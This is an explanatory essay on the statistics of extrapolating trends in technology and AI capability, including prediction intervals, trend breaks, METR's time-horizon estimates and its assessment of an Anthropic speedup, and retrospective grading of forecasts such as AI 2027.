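A *prediction interval* is a range that should contain a future value with a stated probability, such as 95%. How fast it widens as the forecast extends further ahead depends mainly on whether the forecaster believes an error, such as an unusually good result, is a temporary deviation from a fixed line or permanently shifts all later results.

### The error of an extended line

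If the deviations are passing, the standard formula applies. For a line fitted to n points, the variance of the prediction error at a new position x is

s²(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx).

Here s² is the variance of the residuals, x̄ is the average position of the observations, and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from x̄. The 1 accounts for the scatter of the new observation, which remains even if we know the line exactly. The 1/n accounts for uncertainty about the line's height, which shrinks as we collect more points. The last term accounts for uncertainty about its slope. A wrong slope tilts the line around the middle of the data, so it adds no error at x̄ and more error further from it. Spreading the observations over a longer period increases Sxx and reduces this term.

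For the five FrontierMath Tier 4 records, s² is 6.7, x̄ is 4.6 months after July 2025 and Sxx is 55.2:

| | Middle of the data | September 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Height of the line | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Slope | 0 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Standard error (points) | 2.8 | 4.3 | 5.2 |

With so few points, a 95% interval extends 3.2 standard errors to each side, so the forecast for September is 65%, plus or minus 14 points. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, far above that range. The formula accounts for scatter and for errors in the two constants, but not for scores that stop following a line or for a change in the problem set.

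Published intervals can be narrow for the same reason. Ho and colleagues estimated that their capability score grows by 0.45 to 0.67 units a year (95% interval). Over three years, the two ends of that interval give scores 0.66 units apart, which is a factor of 11 in the time horizon by their conversion. Their forecast of 2.6 to 30 weeks spans almost exactly that factor, which suggests that the range reflects little besides uncertainty about the slope.

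### Errors that accumulate

In technology, good years often have lasting effects. A cheaper manufacturing process or a better training method remains available, so later improvements start from a higher level. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, therefore recommend a *random walk with drift*,

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ,

where y is the logarithm of the quantity, μ is its average change per step (the drift) and nₜ is a random shock with variance K². The forecast starts from the latest observation, not from a fitted line, and adds the estimated drift once for each step. If the forecaster has estimated the drift from m steps, the variance of the error τ steps ahead is

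K²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second comes from the error in the estimated drift, which the forecast repeats at every step. With six yearly steps of data and a forecast five years ahead, the bracket is 5 + 25/6 = 9.2, so the variance is 9.2 times that of a single year's shock, or 7.9 times that of a forecast one year ahead.

For the same seven yearly observations, the two models give intervals that widen at very different rates. The table shows their width relative to a forecast one year ahead:

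| Years ahead | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing errors around a fixed line | 1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Random walk with drift | 1 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 8.6 |

The forecaster must also estimate K² from the same few steps, and a short record sometimes looks much smoother than the underlying process. This multiplies the expected ratio of squared error to estimated variance by a further (m − 1)/(m − 3), or about 1.7 for six steps.

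Under this model, the estimated drift is the average yearly change, which equals the last observation minus the first, divided by the number of years. The observations in between help to estimate only the size of the shocks.

We can apply this roughly to METR's original forecast. Suppose we assume that growth in the time horizon typically departs from its yearly average by a factor of 1.5, and treat the data as six yearly steps. The month-long horizon was 4.3 years away from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the typical error at that distance is a factor of three. With the horizon doubling every seven months, an error of that size moves the arrival date about 11 months earlier or later, so a 95% interval would be nearly four years wide. The published range, from late 2028 to early 2031, is a little over two years wide. The factor of 1.5 is an assumption, but a modest one for a measure with such wide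 error bars.

### Hindcasts of technology costs

Farmer and Lafond tested their model with a *hindcast*, which fits a method to data up to a past date and compares its predictions with later data. They used the yearly costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer. For every possible starting year, they estimated the drift and the size of the shocks from the previous five yearly changes, then forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's volatility so that they could pool the results.

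Squared errors grew with distance about as τ + τ²/m predicts, but they were roughly twice as large as the simple random walk implies. That model left out *autocorrelation*, the tendency of one fast year to follow another. If errors are normally distributed and their variance is twice what the forecaster thinks, the coverage of a nominal 95% interval, meaning the share of outcomes that fall inside it, drops to about 83%.

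Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for autocorrelation, the forecast errors closely followed the predicted distribution, so intervals built this way would have had about the right coverage. They chose the autocorrelation strength, 0.63, to fit these same errors, while direct estimates averaged only 0.25. Still, this single value made the errors fit at nearly all of the 20 forecast distances, which was not guaranteed.

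Their forecast for solar panels shows how much uncertainty remains even with a long and steady trend. Prices had fallen by about 10% a year, and the data covered 33 yearly changes. The model still gave about a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

Faster trends were also less regular. The standard deviation of a technology's yearly shocks was about three quarters of its yearly rate of improvement. If this relation held for METR's time horizons, a typical yearly shock would be a factor of 2.5 instead of 1.5, and the interval for the month-long horizon would be more than twice as wide. Applying the relation to time horizons is itself an extrapolation, because the horizons grew faster than any technology in the data improved, and they measure performance instead of cost.

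The hindcast probably makes trends look safer than they are. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant over the whole record, including crude oil and nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the start of the record could not have known to exclude nuclear power. The results therefore describe forecasts for technologies that kept improving, and forecasters do not yet know whether AI will be one.

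### Moore's law and Wright's law

A forecaster can also predict a product's cost from its cumulative production. *Wright's law* holds that the cost falls by a constant factor each time cumulative production doubles. In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues tested it on 62 technologies against several alternatives, including an exponential decline over time, which they called Moore's law. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their conclusion that Wright's law gave the best forecasts and that Moore's law was not far behind. The square root of the error in the logarithm of cost grew linearly with how far ahead the forecast reached, by about 2.5% a year, so the error itself grew faster than linearly.

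Farmer and Lafond note that Nagy and colleagues treated errors as temporary deviations from a trend line, which made their short-range forecasts less accurate.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) explains why the two laws perform so similarly. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate r, and the logarithm of cost falls by ω for each unit increase in the logarithm of production, then cost falls at the constant rate ωr and both laws make the same forecast. Their forecasts differ only when production grows irregularly, which also lets a forecaster estimate ω more precisely.

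Similarly, AI trends fitted against compute and against date diverge only once compute growth changes. Lafond and colleagues also made their test easier than a real forecast by assuming that future production was known.

### Damping long trends

Since errors accumulate, a forecaster might do better by predicting less growth than the trend implies. A *damped trend* shrinks each future step by a constant factor φ, so that a forecast h steps ahead adds

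φ + φ² + … + φʰ

steps of past growth, where an ordinary trend would add h. With φ = 0.9 a year, a five-year forecast contains 3.7 years of growth at the old rate and a ten-year forecast contains 5.9. However far ahead the forecaster looks, the total never reaches nine.

The evidence for damping comes from forecasting competitions, in which researchers test many methods on held-back data. In 1985, Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie tested damped trends on 1,001 series from a competition organised by Spyros Makridakis and found that damping improved accuracy, especially for forecasts further ahead. Damped trends also outperformed undamped ones in a later competition with 3,003 series. Damping helps because many trends weaken or reverse, and because a trend often looks steepest after a run of lucky years.

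Damping METR's original trend with φ = 0.9 a year would delay the date it reaches a month-long time horizon from mid-2029 to spring 2031. This is a reasonable hedge for someone who knows nothing else about the series. But most of the data in the forecasting competitions came from business and economics, and the forecasts for yearly series reached only six years ahead.

Results for technology are mixed. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend methods, describes a comparison of expert forecasts and fitted models for six energy technologies. All the methods tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall, so damping would have increased their errors. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, progress was slightly slower than predicted at long horizons, but forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no statistically significant bias. The case for damping a technology trend is therefore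 weak over a few years and somewhat stronger beyond a decade.

### Lindy's law

Scott Alexander's default for a trend that nobody understands, which he sets out in Astral Codex Ten, is Lindy's law. It has a simple mathematical form. If a trend has lasted t years, the probability that it ends within another s years is

s/(t + s).

The derivation assumes that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the trend's lifetime, T. The trend ends within s more years if T is less than t + s, which means that t/T, the share of its lifetime already over, is more than t/(t + s). Because that share is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, it exceeds t/(t + s) with probability 1 − t/(t + s), which equals s/(t + s).

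Alexander counts from 2019, so in 2026 the trend was seven years old. The formula gives it a 2/(7 + 2), or 22%, chance of ending within two years. The median remaining lifetime is another seven years. Alexander describes this as the lifetime "on average", but the mean is infinite because the formula leaves a small chance of an extremely long lifetime.

Lindy's law is closely related to Laplace's rule of succession. After ten doublings on schedule, it gives a probability of 10/17 that the next seven will also come on schedule, compared with 11/18 under Laplace's rule. Both have the limitation that they are meant for someone who knows only how long the trend has lasted.

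The result depends heavily on the start date, which Alexander himself calls somewhat arbitrary. He also writes that the median wait before a trend changes shape should equal the time since its last change. By that standard the clock should restart in 2024, when METR's time horizons began to grow faster. In the spring of 2026, two years after the change, this gives 2/(2 + 2), or 50%, instead of 22%. The possible answers for December 2026 are even further apart:

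| Start of the clock | Years so far | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, autumn 2012 | 14.2 | 12% |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 7.8 | 20% |
| Faster growth, April 2024 | 2.7 | 43% |
| Speedup at Anthropic, October 2025 | 1.2 | 63% |

The formula doesn't indicate whether progress will speed up or slow down at the next change, so none of these figures is the chance of a plateau. The 2019 to 2024 trend ended because progress sped up. Without further evidence, the 43% doesn't support a forecast of either a slowdown or an acceleration.

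The assumption that we observe the trend at a random point in its life is doubtful too. People single out trends that have already lasted, and they pay most attention when growth is unusually fast. OpenAI reported a 3.4-month doubling time for training compute at about the time the trend ended. The formula would have given that trend, then about six years old, only a 14% chance of ending within a year. But for someone who starts watching a series as soon as it appears, the formula makes an early end look too likely.

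### Detecting a trend break

A *trend break* is a lasting change in a trend's slope or form. The usual way to look for one is to fit two connected lines,

y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − t*),

where the slope is b before the date t* and b + c after it. The speedup is the ratio (b + c)/b. The analyst then checks whether the second line improves the fit by more than chance would.

This check needs a higher threshold when the analyst chooses t* from the data. When the date is fixed in advance, the usual test statistic in a large sample exceeds 3.8 by chance 5% of the time. If the analyst tries every date in the middle 70% of the series and keeps the one with the largest statistic, the 5% threshold rises to almost 9. Anyone who notices a bend on a chart and then tests for a break there has also used the data to choose the date, and should use the higher threshold.

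Epoch AI used a fit of this kind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). With data up to December 2025, it found that the best score had grown by roughly 15 points a year since April 2024, compared with 8 before, which is about 90% faster. Accumulating errors could produce some of this. Suppose yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference in average growth between two adjacent two-year periods then also has a standard deviation of 3 points, so a change from 8 to 15 is 2.3 standard deviations. A change that large would happen by chance about once in 50 times if the date were fixed in advance, and more often if the date were chosen by searching for the best fit.

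The break is still more likely real than not, because METR's time horizons also began growing faster in 2024, and developers introduced reasoning training that year. But both measures rely on many of the same models, so they don't independently confirm the break.

If a trend has a real break, the forecast depends on which years are fitted. A least-squares line through two years of growth at 8 points a year and two at 15 has a slope of 11.5 points a year. Over the next three years, it predicts 10.5 points less growth than a line fitted only to the second period. By Naam's rule of thumb, that is about two doublings of the time horizon at 80% success. But the shorter window has half as much data, so its slope is much less certain.

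For technology costs, Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts improved as they used more history, up to the 16 years they could test. They saw clear trend breaks in their data, but found them neither large nor common enough to make forecasting impossible. AI capability series may be different, because the ECI growth rate nearly doubled within a few years, and including the oldest data may make forecasts worse.

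A total can also grow faster even if each of its parts keeps growing at a steady rate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd plots the combined revenue of frontier AI companies on a logarithmic axis, where it looks like a straight line even though revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased. The best score across all developers can likewise start rising faster if the lead passes to a company that was already improving faster.

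### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 is the best-documented attempt to detect a recent break in a trend. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment and had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use.

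The estimated 1.9-fold speedup in the growth of benchmark scores has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which reflects statistical error within one analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable choices of method. At the ends of that range, three years would bring as much progress as 3.3 or 8.7 years at the old rate.

The scores come from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to hugobowne's notes, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the AECI covers around 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect it to Epoch AI's public data, so the two indices are not directly comparable. A model's AECI score can also change depending on which tests are included. In *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, abstatisticalconsulting notes that Anthropic scored Claude Opus 4.8 on 11 evaluations, down from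 25 at earlier launches, and that the other models' values shifted slightly on the new chart.

Infobae reports that METR's estimate of the speedup was higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's earlier documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three recent ones by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs finished between July and October 2026. Including them makes sense because the question is how fast the company is improving its models, not how fast it releases them.

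An analysis that combines internal and public models has to date them consistently. If it dates older models by their release and the newest by the end of training, usually three months before release, a year's progress seems to take nine months, and growth looks a third faster than it was.

The choice of developers affects the estimate even more than the unreleased models do. When METR included models from every company, its estimate of the speedup fell to 1.4. METR said the gap could exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Epoch AI's public index shows no second acceleration. It has grown by 14 points a year since late 2024, close to the earlier estimate of 15. Forecasters should therefore not apply the 1.9 speedup to AI progress in general.

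METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. The cause matters for extrapolation because AI assistance could strengthen as models improve, while the effect of a single better training method would eventually run out. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

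Readers can't check most of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted so much of METR's report, which Mowshowitz says was about 100 pages long. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment is therefore good evidence that Anthropic sped up, but much weaker evidence of how much or for how long.

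Even complete data would reveal a break only after some delay. If models arrive at a steady pace and errors don't carry over from one model to the next, a slope measured over six months has about 2.8 times the standard error of one measured over a year. If most of the uncertainty in the estimated 1.9-fold speedup comes from the recent slope, an estimate made in the spring of 2026 would have had an interval that just included 1 (no speedup).

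Such delays can affect safety decisions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company that waits for a statistically clear acceleration may act months too late.

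### How often trends jump

Progress can also jump once and then continue at its old rate. Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single step at Claude Mythos and no other change. After a year, a jump may be hard to distinguish from a lasting increase in the rate, because a one-time gain worth a year of progress and a doubling of the rate both produce two years of progress in that time. After four years, the jump has produced five years of progress and the doubled rate has produced eight. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's internal models rule out a single step, but those models are few and all recent.

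Large jumps seem to be rare. A 2020 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, covered 37 historical technology trends and measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, nuclear weapons and a new superconductor in 1987. AI Impacts chose many of the trends because someone suspected a jump in them, so the survey probably overstates how common jumps are. Farmer and Lafond also found little evidence that extreme errors were more frequent than a normal distribution of shocks would produce.

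The survey is less reassuring for a fast trend such as METR's. Explosives had improved slowly for centuries, so one invention could equal thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate. METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, so a jump equal to ten years of progress would have to multiply it by about 140,000. A threefold jump would equal nearly a year of progress, too little to appear among the large discontinuities, but it would still bring a month-long horizon that much closer.

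## How trend forecasts of AI capability have done against later results

In early 2025, several groups published forecasts of what AI systems would be able to do within a year or two, and we can now check many of them. The weight we should give a correct or incorrect forecast depends on what the forecaster already knew.

### Four tests of a trend, from weak to strong

*In-sample fit* is the weakest test. It measures how closely a curve matches the data used to fit it, so a flexible enough curve will always pass.

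A hindcast is a stronger test than a fit to all the data because the forecaster leaves the later results out of the fit. But the forecaster usually knows those results and can choose the method accordingly. If ten methods each have an independent one in ten chance of landing close to the outcome by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A forecaster who tries all ten and reports only the best will probably have an accurate hindcast to show, and readers won't know about the other nine.

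Hindsight can also enter through the data. In January 2026 METR re-estimated older models on its larger set of tasks, which cut the horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7%. Here is what someone would predict for 5 February 2026 by drawing an exponential through just those two models:

| | GPT-4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Implied doubling time | Forecast |
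|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 8.5 min | 56 min | 175 days | 3.7 hours |
| Larger set | 3.6 min | 60 min | 117 days | 7.7 hours |

A forecaster in February 2025 had only the original tasks. Anyone who runs the hindcast today will probably use the newer figures and get a forecast twice as high. That forecast is much closer to the 12 hours METR later measured for Claude Opus 4.6.

In *repeated hindcasts*, the forecaster fits the method to data up to one date, scores its predictions against later results, then moves the date forward and repeats, as Farmer and Lafond did for technology costs. This reduces the effect of one lucky starting date. But the forecasts overlap, so one surprising year makes every forecast that spans it less accurate, and a hundred hindcasts may contain only a handful of separate surprises. If researchers choose the method with the lowest average error, that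 method's error will also tend to look smaller than it really is.

The strongest test is a forecast published before the result, like the Marin Community's registered prediction for its largest model, because hindsight can't influence the method or the data. Such forecasts can still mislead if people remember only the successful ones, or if so many people make forecasts that someone is bound to be right. Loose wording can also make a forecast hard to judge. In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues predicted that in under five years AI agents would independently complete "a large fraction" of software tasks that take people days or weeks. They did not specify the fraction, so in 2030 people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the forecast came true.

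### METR's trend a year later

METR's trend line gives a number that we can check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025 with a horizon of about 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 followed 346 days later. At the 207-day doubling time in METR's revised paper, that is 1.67 doublings, so the horizon should have been 2^1.67 = 3.2 hours. Other doubling times that forecasters could have used in 2025 do better:

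| Doubling time | Basis | Forecast for 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | All years, revised paper | 3.2 hours |
| 143 days | Models of 2024, revised paper | 5.4 hours |
| 4 months | A round figure for the recent trend | 7 hours |
| 104 days | Models of 2024, first version | 10 hours |

METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, so its main forecast was too low by a factor of nearly four. Even the fastest rate in METR's interval for the doubling time, a doubling every 166 days, gives 4.2 hours, which is below the low end of the 5-to-66-hour interval for Opus 4.6. All the other forecasts in the table fall inside that interval, so this one result doesn't show which of the faster rates was right.

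Part of the forecast error comes from the switch to a larger task set, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. If it raised Opus 4.6's horizon by the same percentage, the old tasks would have given about 7.7 hours, still more than twice the forecast. Measurements at that length are also uncertain, because METR had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Lee reports that METR's David Rein stressed on Twitter how noisy the estimate was.

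The stricter 80% horizon at first seemed to show less of a speedup than the 50% horizon. In the revised paper by Kwa and colleagues, the two had doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days at 80% success and every 207 at 50%. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that at 80% success, Opus 4.6 lay on a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. Some METR staff suspected that noise had inflated the recent 50% figures. The 80% horizon caught up a few months later, when Claude Mythos Preview reached 4 hours on that measure.

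The doubling time of 104 days came closest. Kwa and colleagues noted this rate in their first paper, as roughly three months for the models of 2024, but did not consider it robust. It was based on only about six models. We know that the most recent year gave the best forecast only because we have seen the outcome, so this result doesn't justify always using the most recent year. In 2025 a sensible forecaster could have put some weight on each rate, which would have given a range of about 3 to 10 hours.

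### METR's successive doubling times

METR has published many doubling times, and they differ in the years covered and in the tasks used:

| Published | Data | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Models since 2019 | 212 days |
| March 2025 | Models of 2024 | 104 days |
| Revised paper, 2025 | Models since 2019 | 207 days |
| Revised paper, 2025 | Models of 2024 | 143 days |
| January 2026 | Since 2019, larger set for newer models | 197 days |
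| January 2026 | Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days |
| January 2026 | Since 2023, larger set | 131 days |
| January 2026 | Since 2024, original tasks | 109 days |
| January 2026 | Since 2024, larger set | 89 days |
| 20 November 2026 | Updated chart with much longer tasks | 3.6 months (about 110 days) |

The estimate fitted to all years hardly changed between March 2025 and January 2026, even though the horizon had been growing about twice as fast since 2024. Several slow years lower the slope of a line that starts in 2019, so someone who only refits the whole series will be late to notice a change in the trend.

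The choice of tasks also affects the estimated doubling time. For models since 2023, the larger task set shortened it from 165 days to 131, because it lowered METR's estimates for early models and raised them for recent ones. Over two years, growth at these two rates differs by a factor of 2.2. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, so the two sets measure slightly different trends. Errors in the human timings matter less, because the changes of under 10% that ErnestScribbler found are far too small to explain a fall in doubling time from 207 days to 110.

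The newest figure, from Kinniment and colleagues, is close to the rates METR had already found for models since 2024. Growth remained about twice as fast as the original trend, but the doubling time did not keep shrinking. *METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, and included a scenario in which the doubling time returned to seven months by the end of 2026. The new figure is some evidence against that forecast but doesn't refute it, because 2027 has yet to come and a slowdown over a few months would barely change a line fitted to several years. The figure also adds to the evidence against the logistic curve that levelled off below four hours.

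### Repeated hindcasts of benchmark scores

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran one of the few systematic tests of several AI forecasting methods. They used 38 language models and six benchmarks to measure how well each method predicted the scores of *frontier* models, those that no earlier model (or model with less compute) had beaten.

Their *one-step* method predicts a benchmark score directly from the release date x:

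score = σ(ax + b),

where σ is the logistic function. Their *two-step* method first predicts a general measure of capability z from the date and then converts it into a score:

z = cx + d, and score = σ(ez + f).

The study tried two measures of capability. One was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The other was PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The study also tried each method with training compute instead of the date, for a total of six methods.

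Putting the first equation of the two-step method into the second gives

score = σ(ecx + ed + f).

This is again a logistic curve in x, as in the one-step method, so the two methods can produce the same curves and differ only in the data used to fit the constants. In the two-step method, researchers fit the conversion from capability to score on all models, while in the one-step method they can use only the few frontier models. If the two-step method predicts better, it is because it uses more data.

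The researchers sorted the models by date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and finally fitted it to the first three and predicted the fourth. The table shows the *root-mean-square error*, a typical miss that gives extra weight to large ones, in percentage points:

| Intermediate step | From compute | From date |
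|---|---|---|
| None (one-step) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best method, which predicts from date through PC-1, missed by about a third less than the method that predicts directly from date. This improvement is useful, but the evidence for it is limited because there were only three rounds of prediction, each scoring only the frontier models. The comparison also covered six methods on the same results, so part of the best one's lead may be luck.

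Another test used each measure alone to predict scores for all the models, not only the frontier ones. Release date did worst, with an error of 14.6 points, compared with 6.8 for PC-1 and 8.0 for Elo. Developers release many small, cheap models alongside their best ones, so release date is a poor predictor of an arbitrary model's score, and forecasts based on it apply only to the leading model.

### The SWE-bench forecast for January 2026

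Pimpale and colleagues then used the method to predict results that did not yet exist. They chose Elo ratings over PC-1 because nearly every frontier model had one. One of their targets was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from public software projects, and they made two forecasts for January 2026:

- With a simple agent, which gave the model a command line, Python and a file editor, the best models would solve 54%.
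- With the best available agent software, they would solve 87%.

The forecasts differed because of the data from early 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the simple agent and 62.2% with the best public agent.

The high forecast was about 6 points above the 80.9% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5, which it released in November 2025. That miss is within the method's typical error in the hindcasts. The low forecast was about 20 points below the roughly 74% that Opus 4.5 scored on the benchmark's public leaderboard for a minimal agent with only a command line. The second comparison is rough, because Pimpale and colleagues limited their agent to 50 messages and the leaderboard used different limits.

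The researchers had warned that their method did not account for extra computation while a model answers. Reasoning models, which rely heavily on such computation, were new when the researchers fitted the curve. By late 2025, models evidently did much of what clever agent software had previously done for them. The 87% forecast also used a curve that approaches 100%. If any of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions, the true ceiling is lower and the curve will overshoot near the top. Overall, the method predicted the best public score fairly well but was wrong about how models would reach it.

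### A jump that came late, and a trend that was too slow

Forecasters who relied on an argument about what drives progress made different errors. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) described arguments he had found reasonably compelling for very fast progress that year. Developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and finishing much larger training runs, so METR's time horizon might have risen from one hour in February to eight hours by August, or three doublings in six months.

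In August, METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon had doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. He concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than before, without any very large jump. He had expected investment in larger training runs to cause a jump, but it did not come on schedule even though those runs took place.

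The horizon passed eight hours with Opus 4.6, about half a year later than in Greenblatt's fast scenario. This makes his argument look better than it did in August 2025, but we should be careful about giving it credit, because the useful part of the scenario was its date, which was wrong. Without a deadline, a forecast of a jump would always come true eventually if progress continued.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, underestimated how quickly models were improving at cyber tasks. It first estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete doubles every eight months, then shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models exceeded that trend as well. Over a year, task length would grow 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second.

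AISI was right to revise its estimate, but frequent revision can hide how badly a method forecasts, because the latest line always passes near the latest models. A better test compares each line, as published, with the models that came afterwards. By that test, AISI's trend was too slow twice in a row.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, includes forecasts specific enough to check against later results. In the scenario, progress speeds up as AI systems take over more of AI research, so time horizons grow faster than exponentially.

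The scenario's early forecasts were too fast. In August 2025 a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the scenario forecast a SWE-bench score of 85% by the end of that month. The best score had risen from about 64% when the scenario came out to 75%, about half of the expected gain. Another commenter estimated from the scenario's curve that the 80% horizon would be four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, which the commenter called strong evidence against faster-than-exponential growth.

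In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 from the scenario AI 2027. It found that the measures it could quantify had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the progress predicted for one year would take about a year and a half. Publishing the grade was good practice, since few forecasters score themselves on everything they predicted.

Later results reached some of the predicted levels, though behind schedule. Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of four hours in the spring of 2026, only a few months after the date on the scenario's curve. The commenter was right that no model would get there in 2025, but drew a conclusion about the curve's shape too early. On a steep curve, a delay of a few months looks like a huge error because the predicted value for any given date may be many times too high.

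By November 2026 the discussion had shifted back toward faster progress. Zvi Mowshowitz judged that the roughly twofold speedup METR had estimated at Anthropic was several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, said it seemed an intelligence explosion would happen "in 2027 after all". An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. The AI Futures Project also published new timelines. Mowshowitz discusses them in *Quickly, There's No Time* and disagrees with the project, putting the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 below 50%.

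*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025 and was more accurate for 2026, but it is too early to call the forecast a success. METR's 1.9-fold speedup compares the growth of benchmark scores at one company with that company's past growth, whereas the scenario concerns how much AI itself speeds up research. METR attributed about 80% of the extra speed to AI, which implies a speedup from AI of roughly 1.7. The scenario's most important prediction, that this speedup will keep causing further speedup, can't be checked yet.

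How accurate a forecast looks also depends on which tasks it is checked against. Naam finds that from June to October 2026 the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The same forecast can therefore underestimate progress on benchmark tasks and overestimate it on the work that readers take the benchmarks to represent.

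### Experts against trend lines

In 2026, experts mostly did worse than a trend line, although they could in principle do better because they know things that aren't in the data, such as a promising new training method.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, forecast the best measured time horizon at the end of 2026 when it was about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she explains that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She suspected that growth had sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. In February, Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, only one doubling below her median with ten months left.

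Cotra adjusted the old trend in the right direction, but not far enough. METR's 131-day doubling time for models since 2023 gives a time horizon of about 40 hours for the end of 2026, the same as her 80th percentile. It may be impossible to score her forecast exactly, because METR's tasks at the time could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

Greenblatt's forecasts show that errors can go in either direction. He had taken seriously the possibility of a jump in 2025, but it came late. For 2026, according to Mowshowitz, he expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times, while METR estimated about twofold at Anthropic. He may have overcorrected after one disappointing year. A trend line is less prone to this mistake because a single surprise has little effect on it, but for the same reason it adapts slowly to a real change.

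Larger groups have also tended to make cautious forecasts. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts on questions that included the 80% time horizon. It concluded that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. But the dates the panel was forecasting for have not yet arrived, and the institute's conclusion partly assumes that recent growth will continue. If growth slows in 2027, the panel may prove right.

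The comparison between experts and trend lines also depends on which line is used. The line fitted to data since 2019 would have done worse than Cotra's median in 2026, and one fitted to data since 2023 or 2024 would probably have done better. Choosing between them was itself an expert judgement.

### How many independent tests there have been

The forecasts from METR, Pimpale and colleagues, AISI, Greenblatt, *AI 2027* and Cotra amount to far fewer than six independent tests of whether AI trends can be extrapolated. Greenblatt, Cotra and *AI 2027* all relied on METR's horizons, and the other forecasts concern many of the same models from the same few companies. All six also depended on how far developers could push reasoning and reinforcement learning.

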